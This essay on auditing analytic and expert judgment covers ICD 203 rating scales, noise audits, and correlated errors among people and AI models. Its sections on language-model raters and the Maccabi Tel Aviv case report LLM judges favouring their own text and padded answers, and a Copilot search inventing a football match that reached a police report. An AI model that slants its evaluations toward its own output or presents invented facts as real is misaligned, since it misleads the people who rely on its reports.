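Suppose an analyst writes that a president will "probably" lose the next election. ICD 203 defines "probably" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent, so the analyst has expressed uncertainty in the approved way. To score high on the second standard, the analyst would also have to explain the uncertainty (perhaps the only polls come from the capital) and mention what new information would change the estimate.

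Nine ratings are hard to combine into one number. Van Gelder points out that adding them makes every standard optional. A report with poor logic that is excellent in everything else would score 21 out of 24. Multiplying the ratings would solve this, but a report without a chart could score zero. A more sensible rule is to set a minimum for argument and sources and report the other ratings separately. Somebody still has to decide how much each standard matters, which may differ between a two-page warning and a long study.

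*How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three tests that intelligence agencies have applied to their analysis: whether it complied with standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision maker. Riehle considers none of them perfect.

### How many raters an audit needs

If two raters give the same report very different scores, the scores depend more on the rater than on the report. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) published the first experiments on how well raters agree in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. They used a simplified version of the scale, with eight of the nine standards and a maximum of 24 points. The reports were answers to invented intelligence problems, and the raters were postgraduates in London who were familiar with marking schemes but new to this one.

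They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between reports with the differences between raters. It is close to 1 if raters agree about which reports are good, and close to 0 if their scores depend mostly on who did the rating. By convention, a value below 0.40 is poor and one above 0.60 is good.

In one experiment, 41 students read instructions for about half an hour and then rated 27 reports, with three students to a report. The intraclass correlation for the combined scores was only 0.29. In a further experiment, 36 new students spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on how to score a practice report, then rated 13 reports alone. On the ten reports that three of them rated, the correlation was 0.61. Their scores also came closer to those of experienced evaluators who knew the problems well, with the correlation between students' and experts'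 ratings rising from 0.29 to 0.61.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. With only 13 reports, the margin of error on the 0.61 runs from below zero to 0.89. The researchers also chose those reports because raters had disagreed about them most the first time. Some of that disagreement was presumably due to chance and would have shrunk on a second rating even without training.

The Australian research group that had supplied the reports got firmer numbers from a larger experiment. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays trained for two hours and then each rated the same 64 reports. Reliability was 0.37 for a single rater's scores, 0.50 for the average of two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for all fifteen. Van Gelder, a member of the group, is cautiously optimistic because ODNI also involves three people in each evaluation. However, the experiment averaged scores that people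 had reached separately, whereas two of ODNI's raters discuss the report and settle on a joint score, which may simply be the more confident rater's.

An organization can use a standard formula to work out how many raters it needs. If r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters, the reliability of their average is

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.37 this gives 0.64 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the experiment found. A reliability of 0.80 would take seven raters. Few organizations will pay seven people to read every report, but there are cheaper improvements. Removing the standard on visuals, which raters interpreted very differently, raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have.

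An audit of a whole department can also tolerate more error in each rating than an audit of one report, because random errors average out over a hundred reports. But the average is fair only if reports are assigned to raters at random. If the strictest rater always reads the reports on Asia, the Asia desk will seem to reason worse than it does.

### Does good reasoning go with good predictions?

Raters can agree and still be measuring the wrong thing. Van Gelder reports that after the larger experiment, some raters complained that the scale encouraged "box-ticking". A tired rater might check that a report has a section on assumptions without working out whether it covers the important ones. One way to test the scale's validity is to see whether reports with high scores make better predictions.

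Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, rated the reasoning in reports from a four-week training course for analysts in the Dutch armed forces. The trainees wrote about real security questions, using only public sources. Of 248 reports, 105 contained a forecast that the researchers could check. Two raters scored them on seven of the nine standards, giving each a total "Rigor Score" between 0 and 21. The average was 8.2, and the best report scored 15.

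Rigor was associated with accuracy, but the strength of the association depends on how accuracy is measured. The rank correlation between rigor and the forecasts' Brier scores was −0.36, which is negative because lower Brier scores are better. Rigor therefore explains only about an eighth of the variation in the ranking of Brier scores.

The relationship was stronger when the researchers only asked whether the forecast was on the right side of 50 percent. The effect size was 0.50, which means that a randomly chosen successful forecast comes from a more rigorous report than a randomly chosen failed one about 75 percent of the time. But only 17 forecasts failed, so a few different ratings could change this figure considerably. About a quarter of the successful forecasts came from reports with poor rigor.

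The remaining 25 forecasts gave a probability of about 50 percent. If these forecasts reflected real uncertainty, about half of the events should have happened, but only 28 percent did. The reports behind them also had significantly lower Rigor Scores than those behind the successes, and were no better than those behind the failures. An organization could therefore count its fifty-fifty forecasts as a simple warning sign, since a high count may mean that analysts are avoiding conclusions they could have reached.

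Four of the seven standards (sources, assumptions, alternatives and relevance) had no significant relationship with the Brier score. The result for alternatives is disappointing because the course taught trainees to develop competing hypotheses. But many of them did so badly, and a feature that most reports handle poorly does little to distinguish the good ones. Relevance was hard to judge because the trainees were writing for invented customers.

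Several features of the study limit what an agency can conclude from it. The report writers were trainees, and experienced analysts may forecast well without spelling out their reasoning. The researchers applied an American scale to Dutch reports. The two raters agreed well on ten reports they both scored, but they split most of the rest, so most reports had only one rater. The forecast deadlines had also passed, so a rater who remembered what happened could have let it affect the score, as Baron and Hershey's students did. Finally, abler trainees may both write better reports and forecast better. In that case a high Rigor Score would still help identify good forecasters, but teaching people to meet the standards would not necessarily improve their forecasts.

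The Dutch scores also show how hard it is to track the quality of reasoning over time. The average rose from 6.7 in 2021 to 9.3 in 2023, and Manger and van der Weide could not establish why, though the teaching team had changed. Given the spread of their scores, an organization would need about 115 reports in each period to detect a fall of one point. It would also need the same raters to score old and new reports in random order with the dates removed, because raters' standards may change.

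### Business decisions

Companies have no equivalent of ICD 203. The best-known evidence about them comes from *The Case for Behavioral Strategy* (2010), for which Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony surveyed managers about 1,048 major decisions, such as acquisitions and new products. The managers reported which of 17 practices they had followed and how the investment had performed. Some practices concerned the amount and detail of the financial analysis. Others concerned the process, such as whether the group discussed the main uncertainties and heard views that contradicted the senior leader's. Process explained about six times as much of the variation in results as analysis did.

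People often cite this figure to argue for auditing decisions, but the same study contains a less dramatic comparison. Decisions in the top quarter for process had a return on investment 6.9 percentage points higher than those in the bottom quarter, and for analysis the difference was 5.3 points. Good process and good analysis went together, because a group that argues properly tends to notice bad analysis.

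The greater weakness is that the managers reported both the process and the results. A manager whose acquisition made money may well remember a frank and open debate, and one whose acquisition failed may remember that nobody listened. Outcome bias could produce a link between process and results even if the process made no difference. A company could test this better by having outsiders rate the minutes and proposals on the day of each decision and comparing the ratings with returns three years later.

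### When AI helps to write the report

Raters can judge an analyst's thinking from a text only if the analyst had to think to write it. That was a fair assumption when ODNI adopted its standards, because an analyst who wrote a good paragraph on alternative explanations had almost certainly considered some.

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced on April 9, 2026, that analysts will get AI "coworkers" inside the software they use. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. He also disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

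Readers may benefit a great deal from AI. An AI checker can detect in seconds that a report never explains why its main source is credible, and it doesn't get tired. If the scores rise, the reports may really be better. But drafting key judgments is much of an analyst's work, and a model given the standards can supply a section on alternatives, the approved words for probability and a list of assumptions. Two analysts could submit the same text even if one had tested every line of the AI's draft and the other had skimmed it. This can happen even when nobody is trying to inflate a score.

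A spoken defence, which universities have long used to examine doctoral students, would distinguish those two analysts. A reviewer reads the report, then questions the analyst for twenty minutes without letting them use notes or AI. If the report concludes that a ceasefire will probably hold, the reviewer might ask why the analyst rejected the main alternative, or what the conclusion would be if the best source were lying. The second question is especially useful because the answer is probably not in the report. Reviewers could score the answers from 0 to 3 by the same standards as the text. If a unit's text scores rise after it adopts AI while its spoken scores fall, its reports have improved but its analysts understand them less.

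Fluent speakers and senior people will probably score higher in a spoken defence than they deserve. An analyst can also study the AI's reasoning beforehand and defend it well, which shows that the analyst understands it but not that they could have reached the conclusion alone. Before relying on such scores, an agency should repeat Marcoci and colleagues' test by having two panels question the same analysts separately and comparing the panels' scores.

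Logging how analysts use AI takes less effort than rating their reasoning. The software can save an analyst's questions, the AI's answers and each later draft. A reviewer can then count how many of the AI's key judgments the analyst changed, and for how many factual claims the analyst opened the original source. The number of changes can mislead, because an analyst who checks a good draft thoroughly may change nothing, while a careless one may rewrite every sentence for style. The number of sources opened is more useful to an auditor, although an analyst may open a document without reading it.

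### Language models as raters

Seven careful human raters per report would be expensive, so organizations will be tempted to use language models instead. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested the idea in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) by asking models and people which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (81 percent).

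The models did worse when they had to find faults in reasoning. GPT-4 graded answers to ten mathematics questions and got 14 of 20 gradings wrong. It often accepted a mistake in an answer even though it could solve the problem when asked separately. When the researchers had it work out its own solution before comparing, it got only 3 of 20 wrong. Human reviewers might also benefit from sketching their own conclusion before reading the report's. The researchers also padded answers by repeating the same points in different words. Two weaker models preferred the padded version about 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9 percent of the time, so at least some models are prone to the box-ticking that van Gelder described.

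GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models are far better at mathematics. But an intelligence report has no answer key, so a model's error rate on such reports is harder to measure. It would be reasonable to test a model on reports that expert panels have already scored, as Marcoci and colleagues did with their students, and to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

A separate problem arises if the same model drafts a report and rates it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to score their own summaries above those by other models or people. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger this preference was. An agency can reduce the risk by using a different company's model as the rater, though the two models may share some blind spots.

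Fifteen runs of one model do not amount to fifteen raters, because they will mostly make the same mistakes. The formula for pooled reliability assumes that raters make their mistakes independently.

### The match that never took place

An official inquiry in Britain shows what reviewers can establish after unchecked AI output ends up in a report. On October 16, 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group advised that no visiting fans should attend Aston Villa's football match against Maccabi Tel Aviv in the city on November 6, as West Midlands Police had recommended. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing so the group could discuss the matter again on October 24.

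The police report stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham on November 9, 2023, but no such match took place. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, examined the case for the home secretary, reading about 200 documents and holding 20 interviews. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that one interviewee traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

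The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed. The report claimed, for example, that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam the year before. Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, and that pro-Palestinian activists had apparently thrown him in. Cooke attributed only the West Ham error to AI, and much of the rest to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), MPs who later investigated saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. They concluded that the police "failed to do even basic due diligence".

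Copilot's invented match cannot be called the cause of the ban. The group had already given its advice on October 16, and Cooke found that the police briefing that day did not contain these inaccuracies. But a police letter of October 10 had contained some of them, and Cooke believes they were in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. The outcome of the real match cannot show whether the ban was right, because nobody can know what would have happened if the fans had come.

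A rater who applied the ICD 203 standards only to the text might have missed the West Ham error. The sentence gave an opponent, a competition and a date, so it looked well researched, and someone had to look up the fixture to find the mistake. The serious faults were in how the police had produced the report. Some of the information had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence had played no part in preparing the report. An officer had also thrown away his handwritten notes of a call with the Dutch police after writing them up in an email, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

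Even the use of AI was hard to establish. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors and then MPs that the force had not used AI for the report. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported that he later admitted the error in a letter. A speaker said in a House of Commons debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, that the force had not yet authorised staff to use AI at all. Auditors have no log of an unauthorised tool's use unless the organization records what its staff do on its computers, so inspectors had to rely on an interviewee willing to contradict the chief constable.

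The force also failed to correct its claims about Amsterdam. The *Sunday Times* spoke to the Dutch police and publicly questioned the claims a month after the report, but Guildford was still defending them before MPs on December 1. Cooke examined this decision because it had become a scandal, so it is a poor guide to how often the force's reports contain such errors. To find that out, an auditor would have to draw a random sample from all the force's reports and check their facts against the original sources.

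## Noise audits, in which several people judge the same case

Checking a random sample of reports shows how often they contain mistakes, but not whether another officer with the same evidence would have reached a different conclusion. To find that out, the organization has to give the same case to several people who judge it independently. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit in their book *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation among judgments that should be identical.

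### From a set of cases to a percentage

A noise audit suits work that several employees do interchangeably, such as pricing insurance or reading X-rays, where chance decides which of them a customer or patient gets. According to The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, which summarizes the procedure in the book *Noise*, the organization sets up a team that includes experts in the work. The team writes cases like the ones staff normally see. Every participant then judges the cases alone, answering a precise question, usually with a number. The auditors do not need to know the correct answer, because if the judgments vary, the errors vary too, as Kahneman explained to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*.

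To measure the spread, the team divides the difference between two participants' answers by the average of those answers. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* gives the example of two underwriters who quote $9,500 and $16,700. The quotes differ by $7,200, or 55 percent of their $13,100 average. The team repeats this for every pair and averages the results. A small group gives a rough figure. If answers follow a bell curve, the standard deviation has a margin of error of almost half its own value with ten participants and about a fifth with forty.

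The team also asks managers how much they expect the judgments to differ, because professionals rarely learn how a colleague would have handled their case. Sibony told WBUR's *How To Cut Through The 'Noise' That Hinders Human Judgment* (2021) that a judge never hears what sentence another judge would have given the same defendant.

Participants in a noise audit have to answer before they talk to each other. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes three people forecasting inflation. If they write down their forecasts, the numbers differ, but if the boss speaks first, the others move towards the boss's number. Kahneman adds that meetings about difficult cases would be an ideal setting for an audit, except that one person usually prepares the case and steers the others. A hospital that already holds such meetings could therefore run an audit with little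 extra work by having each doctor write down a diagnosis beforehand.

### What the insurer learned

Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman's account of how he became interested in noise while working with an insurance company. About 50 underwriters who insured financial firms against fraud read the same realistic cases and put a price on each. The company's executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10 percent, but they differed by 55 percent.

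strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the book's figures, in which 55 percent is the median for underwriters and 43 percent the median for claims adjusters who assessed identical claims. Another 828 executives from various industries also expected about 10 percent when asked about expert judgments in general. An investment firm that gave all its analysts the same company accounts found an average difference of 44 percent between any two valuations, according to McKinsey Quarterly.

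The insurer's overpriced and underpriced quotes did not cancel out, because a customer quoted too much goes elsewhere, and one quoted too little signs a contract on which the company can expect to lose money.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Some underwriters charge more than others on every case. Kahneman and his co-authors call these constant differences level noise. Pattern noise is what remains once level noise is removed, such as when an underwriter who is usually cheap charges a lot for restaurants. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the formula that connects them:

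system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Suppose Ana prices two policies at $10,000 and $20,000, and Ben prices them at $14,000 and $32,000. Ben charges $8,000 more on average, so each of them is $4,000 from their joint average, and level noise² is 16 (in thousands of dollars, squared). But the gap is $4,000 on the first policy and $12,000 on the second. The variances on the two policies are 4 and 36, which average 20, so pattern noise² is 20 − 16 = 4. Here the company could remove most of the noise by getting Ana and Ben to agree on a general price level. In practice, pattern noise is usually larger than level noise, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Noise*, and agreeing on a general price level would not reduce it.

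Pattern noise includes occasion noise, the variation in one person's answers to the same case at different times. Marketplace's *Wherever you look at human judgements, you are likely to find noise* (2021), an excerpt from the book, describes software developers who estimated how long the same task would take on two separate days. Their estimates differed by 71 percent on average. To measure occasion noise, an auditor has to give people the same case twice, far enough apart that they do not recognise it.

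### Why less noise usually means less error

Noise matters because it adds to error in a predictable way. For any set of estimates of the same quantity,

average squared error = squared bias + variance

Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true value, and noise is the standard deviation of the estimates. If bias stays the same, less noise always means a smaller average squared error, whatever the true value is, so an audit doesn't need the correct answers. But an AI tool can change both bias and noise, and then the auditor needs to know both.

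Suppose five adjusters each estimate the cost of repairing a building, first alone and then after consulting an AI tool that estimates $110,000. The repair turns out to cost $100,000.

| | Before the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The five estimates | 80, 90, 105, 120, 125 | 108, 109, 110, 112, 111 |
| Average estimate | 104 | 110 |
| Average squared error | 310 | 102 |
| Variance | 294 | 2 |
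| Squared error of the average estimate | 16 | 100 |

Four of the five adjusters moved closer to the truth, while the third moved further away, from 105 to 110. The average squared error of the individual estimates fell by two thirds, but the average of the five estimates got worse, going from 4 too high to 10 too high.

If one adjuster handles each claim, the company should be pleased, because a customer's estimate now depends less on who picks up the file. If the company averages all five estimates, it should be worried, because the adjusters' mistakes used to fall on both sides of 100 and mostly cancelled out, and now they all fall on the same side. Spread is therefore harmful when one person decides but can help when people pool their opinions. But it is not valuable in itself. If the adjusters added random amounts to their estimates, the spread and the average squared error would rise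 together, and the pooled answer would be no better.

The audit alone cannot show whether the tool made a pooled answer better or worse. If the repair had cost 110, the same ten estimates would have shown that the tool improved both the individual and the pooled answers. The auditor needs the true values, so it makes sense to use old files with known outcomes, such as those for repairs the company has already paid for or tumours that surgeons later removed and examined, and to choose participants who did not work on them. If nobody will ever know the right answer, the auditor can still check whether the estimates cluster around the tool's answer. Clustering would show that the tool influenced people, but not whether it helped them.

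### Audits with and without AI

Medical researchers often run a kind of noise audit that also checks accuracy. Several doctors read the same images with and without an AI tool, and the researchers compare the readings with one another and with a reference diagnosis. They often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

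People usually agree with one another more when they use an AI tool. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, kappa among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61 with the tool, and the three junior clinicians also became better at telling fractures from healthy hips. The results of *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* are harder to interpret. Pathologists' agreement with one another rose from 0.62 to 0.74, but their agreement with the reference diagnosis rose only from 0.68 to 0.73. Their accuracy improved, but some of the additional agreement may have been on the same mistakes.

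Averages over a whole staff can also hide a difference between beginners and specialists. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, dental students and radiologists looked for early tooth decay with and without an AI tool. With the tool, the students' agreement with the reference rose from 0.59 to 0.66, close to the tool's 0.67. The radiologists' agreement fell from 0.75 to 0.73, well within the margin of error. The gap between the groups halved, mostly because the students improved.

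Groups of readers can still be a useful check on the AI even if it makes them agree more. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection* tested a tool on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease, and agreement among radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74. When at least five radiologists contradicted the tool, they were right 76 times out of 86. Most of the tool's errors were fractures it had missed.

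The best result for pooling comes from *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which only some participants had AI help during the task. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8 percent of the time and majority votes were right 70.5 percent of the time. With AI, those figures rose to 75.5 and 82.6 percent. Voting therefore added about 7 points with AI and less than 3 without it. The remaining mistakes were also more varied with AI, the opposite of what happened to the invented adjusters, so an organization cannot assume that AI will make its staff's errors more alike.

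A tool may also leave noise unchanged. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found that individual radiologists were about as consistent with themselves when they used AI (kappa 0.58) as when they did not (0.57).

These studies measure diagnosis from images, where a reference answer exists and the tool does one narrow job. There is much less evidence about underwriters or policy analysts who consult a general chatbot. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (Xie and Xie, 2025) argues that generative models produce less varied output than people do, but it is a theoretical perspective, not an audit of an organization.

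### Noise in the models

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and how often it does so depends on its instructions. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that algorithms eliminate noise because they have no moods and give the same judgment every time, but this is true only of fixed formulas. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), an AI judge ruled repeatedly on the same submissions. Any two of its rulings disagreed in about 3 percent of cases when it followed fairly strict rules and in 14 to 17 percent when it used its own judgment. Two employees who faithfully followed a judge of the second kind would therefore sometimes give customers opposite answers. The employees might also describe the same case differently, and NTU Singapore's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* reports that models often react more sharply than people to small changes in a situation.

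Models also differ in how severely they judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models score the same answers and found that scores varied two to four times as much between models as they did when one model scored an answer ten times. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that constant differences between AI judges accounted for more than 94 percent of the variance in benchmark results when one judge scored each answer once. Noise audits call such differences level noise, and an organization that lets each department choose its own model may introduce it without noticing.

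A consistent model can still be wrong. Ng, Reese and Zeneli had two models predict the outcomes of court cases in *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, a small hackathon project. The models gave almost the same answers each time but were right about as often as a coin toss. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge marked other AI systems' work as pass or fail. Its verdicts matched its own earlier ones at least 96.5 percent of the time, but matched the benchmark's scoring only 49 to 68 percent of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 attempts that the benchmark had failed, and rerunning it would not show whether the judge or the benchmark was wrong about them.

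A noise audit in an organization that uses AI should also test the model. The auditor can submit each case to it several times, worded as different employees would word it, and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of the employees' own judgments.

### Where a noise audit fits badly

Many of an organization's most important decisions have no interchangeable judges. A company has one chief executive and decides once whether to buy a particular rival. Kahneman accepts that noise is invisible in such cases, but he told WBUR, crediting Sibony with the phrase, that a singular decision is a repeated decision that happens only once. That is a good reason to use the same careful methods for both, but an auditor still has nothing to measure. The closest substitute is to have each board member write down a price or a probability of success before the meeting. Their numbers will differ partly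 because the finance director and the head of engineering know different things, and Kahneman says that team members with different expertise should not give identical judgments.

Test cases are also artificial. An underwriter pricing an invented company cannot call the client and has nothing to lose by being careless, so the audit may overstate the noise in real work. It may also understate it, because everyone gets the same file, whereas two underwriters doing real work might collect different information. An organization can avoid both problems by processing some real cases twice. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has done this with submitted papers. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, reports that when two separate committees reviewed the same papers, the second rejected 49.5 percent of the papers the first accepted in 2014, and 50.6 percent in 2021. If each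 committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, that figure would have been about 75 percent, so the real committees did better than chance but not by a wide margin.

An organization that assigns real cases at random can measure some of its noise without processing any case twice. In one study of randomly assigned American asylum cases, one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another admitted 88 percent, according to Marketplace. Because no two judges saw the same applicant, the comparison reveals level noise but not pattern noise.

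A deeper objection is that some disagreement is legitimate. *Noise* compares judgments to shots at a target, and John Kay's *Book Review* (2021) objects that this treats every decision as if it had a bullseye. Kahneman and Sibony partly answer this by defining noise as *unwanted* variability, but someone still has to decide which variability is unwanted, and arithmetic can't determine that. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses to people with mental health problems. One was consistently stricter than another, which an audit would record as level noise. But they also had different ideas of a good response. One expert's ratings for empathy and for keeping proper boundaries were almost perfectly correlated (0.90), while another's were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them held.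 Before calling such a difference noise, an auditor should show the participants their answers and ask them to explain the disagreement. If each can defend a coherent position, the organization has to settle the difference as a matter of policy.

AI could settle disagreements between judges without anyone noticing. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), examiners marked essays from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules didn't cover a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings. Of 26 language models that marked the same essays, 22 came close to the majority's reading and only one approached the minority's. An exam board that replaced its examiners with one of those models would probably reduce its noise, and the minority reading would disappear without the board having discussed it.

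## How many independent opinions an organization has

If twenty analysts agree that sales will rise, their company may have twenty independent opinions or one opinion repeated twenty times. The difference depends on error correlation, the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same cases in the same direction. A noise audit does not measure this, because it measures only how far judgments differ. Averaging the analysts' forecasts mostly cancels their errors if half guess too high and half too low, but if all twenty worked from the same outdated price list, the average is about as wrong as any one forecast.

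### The effective number of judges

A standard formula turns the error correlation into a number of judges. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantities, that they are equally skilled (their errors have the same variance), and that the errors of any two of them have the same correlation, r. The variance of the error in their average is

variance of one person's error × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

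If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the average has only one nth of a single person's variance. Correlated judges achieve less. The number of unrelated judges who would do equally well is

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Judges | Error correlation (r) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

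Two of these correlations come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which measured 0.77 between AI models and cites earlier research that found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The effective number of opinions can never exceed 1 ÷ r. At a correlation of 0.2, a company that polled all 10,000 of its employees would get the equivalent of five unrelated opinions, only slightly more than it would get from twenty employees.

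To measure r, an organization needs several people to answer the same questions separately, and it needs to know the right answers. It subtracts the truth from each answer, correlates the errors of each pair of people across the questions, and averages the correlations. About 200 questions may be enough, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that the effective number for a panel of AI judges stabilized at around that number of questions.

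The formula's assumptions rarely hold exactly. If one analyst is much better than the rest, the average of all twenty answers may be worse than that analyst's alone, and the effective number does not account for this. Unequal correlations are less of a problem. Suppose the twenty people work in two departments, with a correlation of 0.77 within each department and none between them. The average correlation is 0.36 and the effective number is 2.5, which is correct for a plain average. But one person from each department would supply two unrelated opinions, so the company could stop asking the other eighteen, which it would learn only by looking at the correlation for each pair of people.

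The formula does not account for a constant error. If everybody always estimates 10 percent too high, averaging removes none of that error, and it does not affect the correlation. The organization therefore has to report the average error next to the effective number.

People's errors can also be correlated without anyone copying anyone else. Suppose a bank's officers always judge 600 easy applications correctly and can only guess at the other 400. Each officer is right 80 percent of the time, and they never discuss the files. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.375 because they all fall on the hard files, so three officers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges. A rise in the correlation after the organization adopts AI is therefore more informative than its level in any one year.

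### Do different models make different mistakes?

Having staff use several AI systems may restore little variety. Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus whose outcomes were known. The average correlation was 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent opinions. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for any number of models at that correlation.) The models may have learned some of the outcomes during training, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions on which this seemed likely.

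Some of that correlation would arise between any two forecasters, because the error on a yes-or-no question is the stated probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both. If two people independently pick random probabilities between 40 and 60 percent for events that happen half the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.99. Spiro's figure correctly implies that averaging the three models would improve the forecasts very little, but it exaggerates how alike the models are. The comparison with human forecasters is also uncertain, because the human figures come from other research and not from the same 568 questions.

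Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions and counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models, pairs that were both wrong agreed 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the firm Writer chose the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A buyer who picks two well-known suppliers therefore can't assume that their products' errors are independent.

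Tests published in 2026 gave similar results for newer models. Kohli had nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge in 1,000 cases whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time when they all agreed.

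Panels of people did better in Kohli's study, equivalent to four to six independent judges, but the comparison favours them. Kohli drew the panels' answers from the same 100 people whose majority answer was treated as correct, so a mistake that most of them made did not count as a mistake.

The effective number is also a poor guide to how often everyone is wrong at once. Suppose there are two panels of three loan officers, and every officer judges the same 100 files.

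| Out of 100 files | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by each officer | 20 | 20 |
| Files that any given pair both get wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Effective number of judges | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Files that the majority gets wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Files that all three get wrong | 10 | 0 |

In Panel A, all three officers share ten mistakes and make the rest alone. In Panel B, each pair shares ten mistakes that the third officer avoids. The correlation between pairs is the same in both panels, but Panel A's majority is right far more often. However, when Panel A's majority is wrong, nobody objects, while one officer objects to each mistake Panel B's majority makes.

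In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. A company that chooses among the models' answers, by vote or by any other rule, must be wrong on those problems. The figure rests on only 17 problems, and it may be too high, because a mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong. Still, an organization can easily count the past cases on which all its people, or all its models, were wrong.

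An organization can also look for models that fail differently from the ones it has. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from five models on 113 questions. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro from the best team barely reduced its accuracy, because their forecasts were so similar. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but removing it hurt the team most, because its forecasts differed from the others'. The researchers, who work at the company Mantic, give no margins of error and consider the ranking of the models' contributions more reliable than their exact sizes.

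*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A statistical procedure that learned how to weight the models tended to favour those with unusual errors, and accuracy had little effect on the weights. On 94 questions about events after the models' training, the weighted forecasts had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average (lower is better). Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, only slightly worse than the weighted forecasts, so this is thin evidence for choosing models by their independence.

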